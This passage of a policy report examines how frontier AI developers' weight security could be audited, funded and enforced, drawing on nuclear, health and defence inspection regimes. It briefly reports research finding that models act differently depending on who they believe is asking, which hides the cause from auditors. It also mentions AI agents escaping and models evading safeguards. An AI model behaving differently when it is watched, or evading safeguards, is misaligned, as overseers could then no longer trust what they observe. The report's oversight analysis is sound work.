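A team that moved among six developers would also learn how all six protect their weights. An official might do better to choose among the teams without a conflict of interest, leave each in place for two or three years, and publish the reasons for the choice. This would protect less against favouritism by the official than a random draw would.

Whether a company's security is adequate is a judgement, so it is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which a second technician can measure again. Parts of a security audit are still easy to repeat. A second team can count the copies of the weights, sample different approvals and try to exceed the transfer limit. The team would have to come within days or work from records that nobody can alter. Otherwise, a different result might mean only that the company had changed its settings.

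The plants in Gujarat also faced legal limits and a regulator with the power to punish them. If a developer has promised only "appropriate" protection and nobody outside the company reads the report, an honest audit may change very little. Under California's plan, the state would receive the findings, and the proposed baseline standards could set limits for developers to meet.

### Five ways to pay

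A levy raises the money, and a central pool determines which auditor receives it. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together, but a levy can also fund an overseer while companies still hire their own auditors, as the PCAOB's levy does.

| Arrangement | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee pays | The developer | Quick to arrange, and the developer bears the cost | The auditor wants to be hired again |
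| A levy funds an overseer | The developer, under supervision | Somebody independent can re-check the work | The auditor still wants to be hired again |
| A central pool pays | A public body or an independent board | The developer cannot reward a gentle report | The body may choose badly or pay too little |
| An insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a weakness | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
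| The state pays | A government agency | The auditor has no client to please | Budgets and politics affect the work |

A levy on revenue could spread the cost more fairly than a flat fee. If the covered developers together earned $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $20 million, enough for six audits at $3 million each, with $2 million left for re-checks. A developer with revenue of $500 million would contribute $50,000, and one with $50 billion would contribute $5 million. Pooling this money would also partly address the complaint that compulsory audits favour the biggest companies.

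An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate audit, but only up to the limit of its policy. If it covers $500 million of a developer's losses and a theft would cost third parties $9 billion, it will pay for an audit that protects its $500 million but may see no reason to pay for more.

Government inspectors can hold security clearances, but governments are slow to hire them. A government that wants a national champion to succeed may also not welcome a report that delays the company's next model, and a government in a public quarrel with a developer may be tempted to find fault with it.

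Of the five arrangements, a central pool has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, in an industry with far more companies and auditors than frontier AI has. Until such a pool exists, a state could improve the auditee-pays model by requiring multi-year contracts that the developer cannot cancel because of a finding. Re-checks would help under any of these arrangements and would show fairly soon which auditors to stop using.

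### Whether there are enough auditors

Nobody has published a reliable count of people who can audit a frontier developer. The letter with more than 200 signatures does not provide one, because many of the researchers who signed it do not audit companies. The same few organizations, such as METR and Apollo, appear repeatedly in the public work.

Auditing the six Accord signatories would take 72 people if each company needed six to examine safety and another six to examine security. Finding that many people with the right skills would be hard. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited. Auditing one developer might therefore require a chip specialist, a network engineer, an expert on how insiders are recruited and blackmailed, and someone who understands AI agents. People with these skills can usually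 earn more by working for a developer.

Security auditors are probably less scarce than safety auditors. Banks, cloud companies and governments already hire outsiders to break into their systems, and these testers can find an unguarded backup without knowing how to train a model. The scarcest auditors are those who can judge defences against a state intelligence service, or tell whether a developer's own AI agents could escape. When the Assembly was considering AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

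Hiring more people would not solve every problem of keeping pace. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor who tests an agent may see unusually good behaviour without any sign of the cause. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

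Auditors can use AI to review more evidence, as METR and Redwood did, but they would be unwise to rely on the audited developer's own model, since it might share the faults they are looking for.

How auditors are paid also affects how many there will be. A firm has little reason to train 20 specialists for a client that can cancel next year. The Illinois mandate gives it steadier demand from 2028, and a pool that made three-year assignments would give it enough certainty to hire people before it needed them.

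## What has made security inspection work in other industries?

Even a competent, well-paid auditor can fail to improve security if the requirements are weak or nobody acts on the findings. American regulators and industry bodies have dealt with this problem for decades. In a RAND report on securing frontier AI, Mitch and colleagues studied seven of these organizations' schemes.

| Scheme | What it protects | Who runs it |
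|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulation under the Atomic Energy Act | Power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Sites that hold dangerous chemicals | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| HIPAA, a health privacy law | Patients' records | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | A Department of Defense agency |
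| DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause | Other sensitive defence information | Department of Defense |
| NERC CIP | The electricity grid | An industry body and a federal energy regulator |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | A council set up by the card industry |

### Four elements

All seven schemes have institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement, though the strength of each varies. Mitch and colleagues found that when one of the four is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps in their security.

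Institutional capacity means having the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the scheme. For years, the electricity grid's industry body, NERC, oversaw voluntary standards that some companies didn't fully follow. In 2005, two years after a major blackout, Congress gave NERC the power to penalise companies that violated the standards.

Security requirements can prescribe a method or an outcome. An auditor can check from records whether a developer follows a method such as "two people must approve every transfer of the weights". An outcome such as "no foreign state can steal the weights" lets the developer choose its defences, but the auditor must then judge whether they are good enough. One security manager said in an interview that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one expert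 warned that companies may meet every rule and assume they are secure.

The overseer uses verification to find out whether companies comply. The Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of them and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor login. The department later required many contractors to get outside assessments under the CMMC programme.

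Enforcement can mean a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Regulators seldom use the harshest penalties. They usually give the company a deadline to fix the problem, and punish it if it is reckless or keeps failing.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which scheme produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the companies are. Government watchdogs have examined some of the schemes more closely, and their findings differ sharply between industries.

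### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its own inspectors. Some are stationed at each nuclear power plant and watch daily operations, while security specialists visit to examine particular subjects. Every three years, the NRC also stages mock attacks on each plant.

A nuclear regulator first sets a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, training and weapons. RAND's security levels could define the attackers for AI developers in the same way, but a nuclear plant, unlike an AI developer, cannot choose to prepare for a weaker attacker.

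The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the mock attacks worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, rehearsed attacks on a model of it, and devised scenarios to exploit its weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force with simulated weapons then tried to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor. One team of guards tried to stop the attackers while another guarded the plant against real threats.

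If a test exposes a serious weakness, the plant has to correct it or put temporary protection in place, and inspectors stay until it does. The NRC can also fine the plant, order more inspections, shut it down or revoke its licence.

#### Evidence that security improved

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter protection.

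The tests were also infrequent and unrealistic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed them after the attacks of September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) found that the NRC tested each plant only once every eight years, using mock attackers who carried rubber guns and had no training in terrorist tactics.

Routine inspections could make security look better than it was. At one plant, detectors found metal on several people, but guards let them in without searching them by hand. The NRC put this in a category of violation that required no written response from the plant and no check that the problem had been fixed. The agency still rated the plant's security as meeting its objectives.

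The NRC then raised the number of attackers that plants had to defeat, trained the mock attackers in military tactics, gave both sides laser equipment and moved to a three-year testing cycle. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), investigators watched the new tests, including two at the same site. In the first test at that site, attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios. They reached their targets in two of the scenarios, though it was unclear whether guards had already "shot" them. The NRC made the site install more equipment immediately and scheduled another test.

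By their own account, the site's managers spent $37 million on security over the next six months. They raised guard posts to improve the view, demolished buildings that attackers could hide behind and added cameras. The NRC concluded that the site was adequately defended in the second test. This is strong evidence, though from only one site, that inspection improved security and not just paperwork, because an independent watchdog saw the site before and after.

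GAO also saw ways a plant might do better in a test than in a real attack. Before one exercise, an employee made gestures that could have told the guards which targets the attackers had chosen. The mock attacks tended to start soon after the agreed period began, so guards could guess when to expect them.

In 2025 the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Lyman, a critic of the NRC, agrees that plants perform much better than in the 1990s, and says that about 5% to 10% now fail each year. The tests have changed, so the early and recent results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real because the later tests used more mock attackers and trained them better.

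#### Counting findings

The number of problems inspectors report is weaker evidence. In 2015 the NRC carried out 242 security inspections and recorded 138 findings (Tabirian 2016, *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*). In 2025 it carried out 162 and recorded 64. Plants may have become more secure, but inspectors also looked at less. From June 2025, they normally checked only the minimum number of items the rules required.

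The NRC put 62 of the 64 findings in its lowest categories of seriousness. It also gave its lowest rating, "very low" significance, to all eight exercises it judged ineffective between 2018 and 2025. Someone who read only the ratings would not know that a plant had failed its mock attack. An AI regulator that published only a colour or a grade could mislead buyers in the same way.

Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, although only 26 of the 285 completed inspection procedures covered it. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature. An industry can apparently become good at stopping armed intruders while still having many problems with its computers.

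#### The retreat of 2026

On 3 April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to cut back its reactor security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new programme will keep the same basic goals with about half the resources. After 2028, plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) adds that the NRC will inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, and will stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective".

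Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that plant staff know their own buildings best, so their involvement will make the mock attacks more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target. Groom also expects guards and attackers to learn more when they no longer worry about winning.

Lyman objects that a plant running its own test can arrange it so that its guards win. The industry proposed a similar system in the late 1990s, and the NRC officer who had led the tests called it "meaningless" rubber-stamping. In *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, Gardner reports the NRC's reply that conflicts of interest are much less of a concern when the purpose is training instead of passing or failing.

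However, training and testing have different uses. A team may learn a lot from an exercise it designed itself, but outsiders can learn little from the result about whether the team could stop an attacker who chose the time and route. Without independent tests and labels, it will also be hard to tell whether plants are getting better or worse.

### Hospitals and health insurers

HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, including hospitals and insurers. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces it, at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. It cannot visit them all regularly, so it carries out some random audits but relies heavily on complaints and on organisations reporting their own breaches.

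Under HIPAA, each organisation has to assess its own risks and choose suitable protections. Large hospitals have security staff who can do this, but small practices have struggled with it. In the early years, the US Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on these self-assessments. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread violations, and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records despite these self-assessments.

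In 2024 the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the audits were too narrow to assess properly how well organisations protected electronic records. The department also had less capacity to investigate as its workload grew. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. The rise in breaches does not prove that HIPAA failed, since hospitals were also moving more of their records onto computers, where thieves could reach them.

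After a failure, the department often requires a plan with deadlines for fixing it. It can also impose fines, and deliberate or grossly negligent violations can lead to prison. It publishes a list, nicknamed the "wall of shame", of breaches that affect more than 500 people. The list gives hospitals a reason to avoid breaches, but it omits hospitals with poor security that have been lucky so far.

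### Chemical plants

Officials created CFATS because theft or sabotage at a chemical plant could harm people outside it. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites it covered. The rules applied only to sites with large enough quantities of high-risk chemicals, so a small laboratory did not have to meet the same requirements as a refinery.

The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and let sites choose how to meet them. A university, for example, could control access to one laboratory instead of fencing its whole campus. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which federal officials reviewed and helped to improve. When a site fell short, officials usually gave it a schedule for fixing the problem.

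This flexibility suits varied sites, but officials still have to keep their guidance up to date. A 2020 GAO review, which Mitch and colleagues cite, found that the government had not updated its CFATS cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Guidance for AI developers would become useless much sooner than that.

There is little evidence on whether CFATS made attacks less likely to succeed. Attacks on chemical plants are too rare for their number to show whether it did, and reviewing a site's security plan is weaker evidence than trying to break in. The legal authority for CFATS expired in 2023, so CISA could no longer use it to make sites protect their dangerous chemicals.

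### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used the seven schemes to sketch four ways of securing frontier AI.

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 calculations to train would face regular audits, and government hackers would try to break into its systems. The developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and might have 30 days to fix a critical weakness. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that limit would be $1 billion, compared with the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. The regulator could also halt the training of new models.

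One proposal would let federal agencies buy only from AI developers that had passed an outside audit. It would extend FedRAMP, the government's existing approval system for cloud services. The required security would depend on the data involved, and developers would have to reach the equivalent of SL5 for Secret and Top Secret data. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet do that, so agencies might have to either go without the best models or relax the standard.

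Under industry certification, developers would form a body to set standards, approve auditors and publish a list of certified companies. Joining would be voluntary, but members who broke the rules would lose their certificates. Such certificates can be unreliable. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check compliance with PCI DSS missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

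Under self-regulation with government help, no developer would have to pass an audit. The government would help with standards, share intelligence about attackers, test developers' defences and help to vet their staff.

Mitch and colleagues rate how well each model would limit the burden on developers. The table below converts this into the burden itself.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
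|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. They also rate the burden of industry certification inconsistently, as light in their summary but moderate in their detailed comparison.

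The two "high" ratings for government-enforced standards also depend on a capable regulator. HIPAA is compulsory but has had too few investigators, and CFATS was compulsory until its authority expired. A law creating an AI regulator would need to provide steady funding and avoid an expiry date that lets enforcement lapse by default.

### How far the comparison holds

#### Few companies

Having few developers to inspect is an advantage. If a regulator had 60 investigators and ten developers to cover, it could assign six to each. That would be enough to know each company well, and the regulator could stage a mock theft at each one every year.

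But a handful of powerful companies can also pressure a regulator. When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, its staff dropped some weapons from the draft after the industry objected. The NRC attributed the changes to further analysis, but GAO thought the process made it look as though the industry had influenced them. The commissioners then left out two more weapons that their staff considered plausible, without setting criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defend against. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to require defenses only against attackers that developers can afford to stop. It could make such pressure harder to hide by publishing its criteria and separating the staff who assess the threat from those who negotiate with companies.

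#### Fast-changing systems

A nuclear plant's walls and fences usually change slowly, so a test every three years can remain informative. That schedule would not suit AI developers. If the chance of an important change is 10% each month, as assumed earlier, a finding would have about a 2% chance of still being accurate after three years.

#### No settled standard

Experts disagree about which defences would stop an attack by a state, so a detailed rulebook could require the wrong ones. Mitch and colleagues suggest prescribing basic protections and setting required outcomes for the hardest threats, but someone still has to judge whether a developer has achieved those outcomes.

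A mock theft can help, because testers don't need an agreed list of defences to find out whether they can copy a file. If they succeed, the developer has a problem even if it is certified. A better-equipped attacker might still succeed where the testers fail.

Developers also need such tests more than nuclear plants do, because a spy could copy a model without anyone noticing, whereas a successful attack on a reactor would be hard to miss.

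#### State attackers

The nuclear evidence is least useful for judging whether a private company can keep out a foreign government, the threat that worries many AI security specialists most. NRC rules do not require plants to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, so the improved test results show only that private guards can learn to stop a defined group of terrorists.

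The programme for classified information is a closer model for that problem because it exists to protect national secrets. The government sets detailed rules, and a contractor that breaks them can lose its clearance for classified work. Frontier developers would probably need government help as well as rules, because a company can't match the state's knowledge of foreign spies. A regulator could combine compulsory standards with the intelligence sharing and staff vetting that Mitch and colleagues list under self-regulation.

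## What would make a developer choose to be audited?

Until the Illinois mandate begins in 2028, a frontier developer will usually agree to a security audit only if it expects to gain more than it loses. Governments can change what it stands to gain or lose. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American schemes and found that the bodies behind them added rewards and penalties because they did not trust market forces to produce enough security.

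### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about profit will volunteer for an audit if:

*extra sales + public contracts + lower premiums + lower expected liability + subsidy > fee + staff time + repairs + delay + harm from bad findings*

Each term measures the difference the audit makes. Sales and contracts count as profit, not revenue. The repair term is the cost of repairs the developer would not have made anyway, minus what the developer saves because thieves are less likely to succeed.

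Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is about to launch a product that should earn $20 million a month in profit. It is considering a $1 million audit, and the government offers a tax credit worth 25% of the fee. The developer suspects that the auditor will object to an old storage system, and replacing it would delay the launch by a month. It also sees a 10% chance of an embarrassing finding that would cost it $15 million in lost customers.

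| Gain | $ million | Cost | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra private sales | 6 | Fee | 1 |
| Public contracts | 8 | Staff time | 0.5 |
| Lower premiums | 0.5 | Repairs | 3 |
| Lower expected liability | 1.5 | One month's delay | 20 |
| Tax credit | 0.25 | Expected harm from bad findings | 1.5 |
| Total | 16.25 | Total | 26 |

The developer refuses the audit because agreeing would lose it $9.75 million with the credit, compared with $10 million without it. If the government paid the whole fee, the developer would still lose $9 million.

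The credit changes the developer's decision only for a very narrow range of repair times. Each day of delay costs about $670,000, so the developer would accept a delay of up to 15 days without the credit and 15 days and 9 hours with it. If the repair takes less than 15 days, the developer would have bought the audit anyway, and the credit gives it money without changing its decision.

The example assumes that the developer never recovers a lost month of sales. This is plausible if a better model will replace this one within a year, especially if customers can sign with a rival in the meantime. If customers would wait, the delay would cost much less, and the developer might well agree to the audit.

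Shortening the delay would therefore save the developer more than subsidising the fee. If the auditor started two months before the launch, the developer could replace the storage system while engineers finished the product. It might also launch on time with temporary protection, which the NRC allows at nuclear plants that fail a test. With a one-week delay, the total cost would fall to about $10.7 million and the audit would pay for itself without any credit.

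Society may still want the audit when the developer does not. In the earlier example, a control cost $50 million a year, and outsiders gained $180 million a year from the lower risk of theft. A government could reasonably pay $10 million to get a similar control installed. But only the developer has even a rough idea of what a delay would cost it, and it has an incentive to exaggerate.

### When silence looks suspicious

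A rival with modern storage would expect no delay, so it would gain $10 million from the same audit even without the credit. Voluntary audits therefore tend to attract the developers with the least to fix. This matters less if buyers notice which developers decline to be audited.

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how buyers can come to treat a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign. For example, if buyers could see how secure four developers were, the developers might earn $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million in extra profit. Without audits, buyers cannot tell them apart, so each earns the average, $25 million.

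If audits cost nothing, the most secure developer gets one and earns $40 million. Buyers then know that the unaudited developers no longer include the most secure one, so the average for the remaining three falls to $20 million. The second developer can earn more by proving that its security is worth $30 million, so it gets an audit too. The third does the same for the same reason. Buyers can then infer that the last developer is the least secure without seeing an audit. Economists call this process unravelling.

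Costs can stop some developers from volunteering. If an audit costs each developer $12 million, including repairs and delay, the best one still volunteers, because it keeps $28 million, more than the $25 million it would earn by staying silent. The second stays silent, because an audit would leave it with $18 million instead of $20 million. The third would volunteer only if the cost fell below $5 million.

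Buyers also need to know that a developer that reports no audit could have had one. If there are too few auditors, a developer with terrible security can say it has no audit because it is on a waiting list, and buyers cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason. More auditors would make this excuse less believable.

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people with poor results often withheld them, and the people on the other side were not sceptical enough when they did. A hospital's purchasing department may make the same mistake, particularly if the developer displays a SOC 2 badge instead of an audit of the model weights.

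Buyers must also be able to compare audits. A developer could commission a quick review of its best-guarded system and call it an independent security audit. If buyers cannot distinguish this from an AAL-2 audit of the whole company, a developer gains little by commissioning the deeper audit. A developer could also commission several private reviews and publish only the most favorable. A public register that listed each audit before the auditor reported its findings would make this harder.

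Even well-informed buyers may not care about harm to strangers, and some developers have no customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. They add that other developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

### What a government can offer

A government can increase a developer's gains from being audited by acting as a customer, landlord or permitting authority, or by paying part of the audit's cost. Few of the existing tools for doing this were designed to protect model weights.

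| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches | What it rewards | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | In force | Cloud services sold to federal agencies | Required controls in the authorised service | Leave the research cluster outside the boundary |
| CMMC | Self-assessment in force, mandatory outside certification suspended | Defence contractors | Required controls around sensitive defence data | Overstate its own score |
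| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Law, but its framework was apparently unfinished | The Pentagon's AI contractors | Protection of the AI they supply, including weights | Guard the model it sells and neglect the next one |
| Permits, land or power tied to security | Proposed | Companies that build data centres | Security at the site | Pass at the start and relax later, or train elsewhere |
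| Tax credit for frontier audits | Idea only | Mainly profitable developers | Spending on audits | Relabel ordinary security work as an audit |
| Grants | Britain funds new assurance methods; grants for frontier audits are an idea only | Whoever wins the grant, including companies without profits | A promising application, or finished work | Claim money for work already planned |
| Publicly funded audits | Some security services for defence contractors; a programme for frontier developers is an idea only | Developers the government selects | Agreeing to an inspection | Steer inspectors towards the best systems |

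### Public purchasing

#### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, lets one security review serve many federal agencies. A cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor to test its service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse that evidence, so the company does not have to start again with each customer. It must keep reporting on its security and undergo a new assessment every year.

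Under FedRAMP, the company pays its own assessor, which creates the usual conflict of interest. But a federal official sees the evidence before buying, which a private customer seldom does.

In a GAO review published in January 2024, agencies' and cloud companies' estimates of the cost of FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted costs differently. Authorisation has often taken a year or more, although in 2025 FedRAMP introduced a faster route that relies more on automated evidence. GAO found that, despite the cost and delay, the number of authorisations at the 24 largest agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. A company can spread the cost over many contracts, which helps explain why it would seek authorisation.

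Like a SOC 2 report, FedRAMP covers a service and may leave out a frontier AI developer's research cluster. A developer can also sell its model through a cloud company whose service is already authorised, and the assessor may then never examine the developer's own systems.

The FedRAMP-style authorisation for AI that Mitch and colleagues sketch would assess the developer as well. The White House budget office could start it through purchasing policy, without a new law from Congress. But developers could choose not to sell to the government, so very strict requirements might drive them away.

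#### CMMC

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how a purchasing rule can fail even when the customer is very large. It has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protection of contract information, and contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers more sensitive material, such as technical drawings, and requires 110 controls. Some Level 2 contractors can also assess themselves, while others were supposed to need a certificate from an outside assessor. Government assessors handle Level 3.

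The Pentagon introduced CMMC in 2020, simplified it in 2021 and did not start phasing it in until November 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026; it was due on 10 November and would have made outside certification a routine condition of many contracts.

Cost was one reason. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon cited government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The difference suggests that most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting them, not from the outside check. This fits the inequality, in which the fee is one of the smaller costs.

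At a congressional hearing in November, Lyndon Lattie said that his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any necessary fixes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he wanted the Pentagon to keep its standard but say more clearly which information needs protection, because vague labels lead companies to secure far more than they have to.

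Contractors also had to wait for audits. In May there were only around 100 outside assessors, while experts quoted in Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) thought the programme needed thousands. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some suppliers were reconsidering defence work because of the costs and the long waits.

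In September the Pentagon told its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from current contracts and those still open to bids. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, and officials still carry out selected checks. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and called it a check at one point in time. That criticism of certificates is fair, but it also applies to self-assessments, which nobody independent has checked.

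A review task force has since proposed short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place as of the November hearing.

#### What happened when certification became optional

The pause also tested whether contractors would pay for outside certification that the Pentagon no longer demanded. In a survey by the cybersecurity company Redspin, 78.2% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that about 22% had delayed or slowed their efforts. Three-quarters saw value in Level 2 certification beyond qualifying for contracts.

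These figures probably overstate the appeal of voluntary audits. Redspin's vice president is a CMMC assessor, and a company that had lost interest in certification might not have answered. Some contractors may also expect the rule to return. Others still face pressure from the larger companies they supply. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said those companies had paused their own CMMC requirements.

Pressure from companies such as banks and cloud providers could be useful for frontier AI, because they can keep insisting on audits after a government changes its mind. But they will probably insist only on checks that protect their own data.

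#### Penalties for a false self-assessment

A contractor that assesses its own security still takes a legal risk if it lies. In November 2026, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had charged the government while knowingly failing to meet its security requirements. The allegations included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments but did not identify any breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

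This kind of penalty gives contractors a financial reason to be honest even when no auditor visits. If an outside assessment cost $593,800 and removed the risk of a $13 million settlement, it would be worth buying for that reason alone once the chance of a settlement exceeded about 4.6%. But the penalty depends on someone discovering the false statement, and a contractor that sincerely overestimates its own security may not have committed fraud.

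#### Would the same rule work for frontier AI?

The fee that drives away a five-person workshop would hardly matter to a developer with $5 billion in revenue. Even $593,800 would be about 0.01% of that. The Pentagon could therefore require audits of its few frontier AI suppliers without repeating the worst of CMMC's costs. It would also need far fewer assessors, though they would need rarer skills. Model weights are a limited set of files, so a developer could mark them out much more easily than a manufacturer can separate the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing.

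Government contracts can also be large enough to affect the decision. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A contract that paid the full amount at a 20% profit margin would earn the developer $40 million. If the developer in the example could win such a contract only by passing an audit, that $40 million would replace the $8 million of public contracts in the table. Its gains without any tax credit would rise to $48 million, enough for it to accept the month's delay.

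But having few suppliers weakens the Pentagon's bargaining position. If two of the best developers refuse an audit, the Pentagon may waive the rule rather than use worse models. A contract also offers nothing to a developer that cannot or will not sell to the military. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies but left out Anthropic, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A Pentagon rule would then have given Anthropic no reason to be audited, even though its model weights would have been just as attractive to thieves.

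Civilian agencies, hospitals and foreign governments could fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes areas such as health and defence, and specify the depth of the audit, the risks it covers and the auditor's accreditation. They accept that purchasing rules would not cover developers that do not sell to governments.

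### Attempts to extend purchasing rules to AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The rules are meant to protect the system's model weights, source code, training data and methods, so they could apply at the developer's own sites.

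The Pentagon must write a framework that deals with insiders, tampering, poisoned data and theft. Its strictest requirements should give the most capable AI systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for computers that handle matters such as intelligence and military command. Unlike CMMC, the framework therefore has to consider how attractive a particular model is to a skilled attacker. The Pentagon must then put the requirements into its contract rules.

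Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of extra security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A developer could cite this requirement to resist the month-long repair in the example. But an official who has to weigh both might notice that the repair protects people who have no say in the developer's decision.

The section does not expressly require an outside audit. It directs the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. When Congress passed the section, CMMC was moving toward routine outside assessments. Those assessments are now suspended, so an AI framework built on CMMC today could rely on developers' own assessments.

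Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a status report due by 16 June 2026, which has passed. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, an undated guide by a consultancy that helps companies comply, says the framework was still in development after the CMMC suspension. CMMC took about six years from its start in a defence act to its first phase. At that pace, AI contractors would not face the new rules until around 2031.

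Two neighbouring sections of the act are easy to confuse with this one. Section 1512 covers the security of AI that the Pentagon itself uses. Section 1533 requires, by June 2027, a framework for assessing AI models, including their security, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

#### Reports from the largest contractors

A Senate bill from October 2026 would give the Pentagon more information without requiring an audit. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to say who can reach their model weights, describe their security and disclose attempts by their models to evade safeguards. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it and confirm every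 90 days that their information is still accurate.

This would cover the quiet thefts that the Illinois law probably misses. It would also give a future auditor dated claims to check. But the Pentagon would still rely on the developer's word. A company might also try to stay below the threshold by signing two contracts for $60 million, unless the final rules added them together.

#### Speed as a reward

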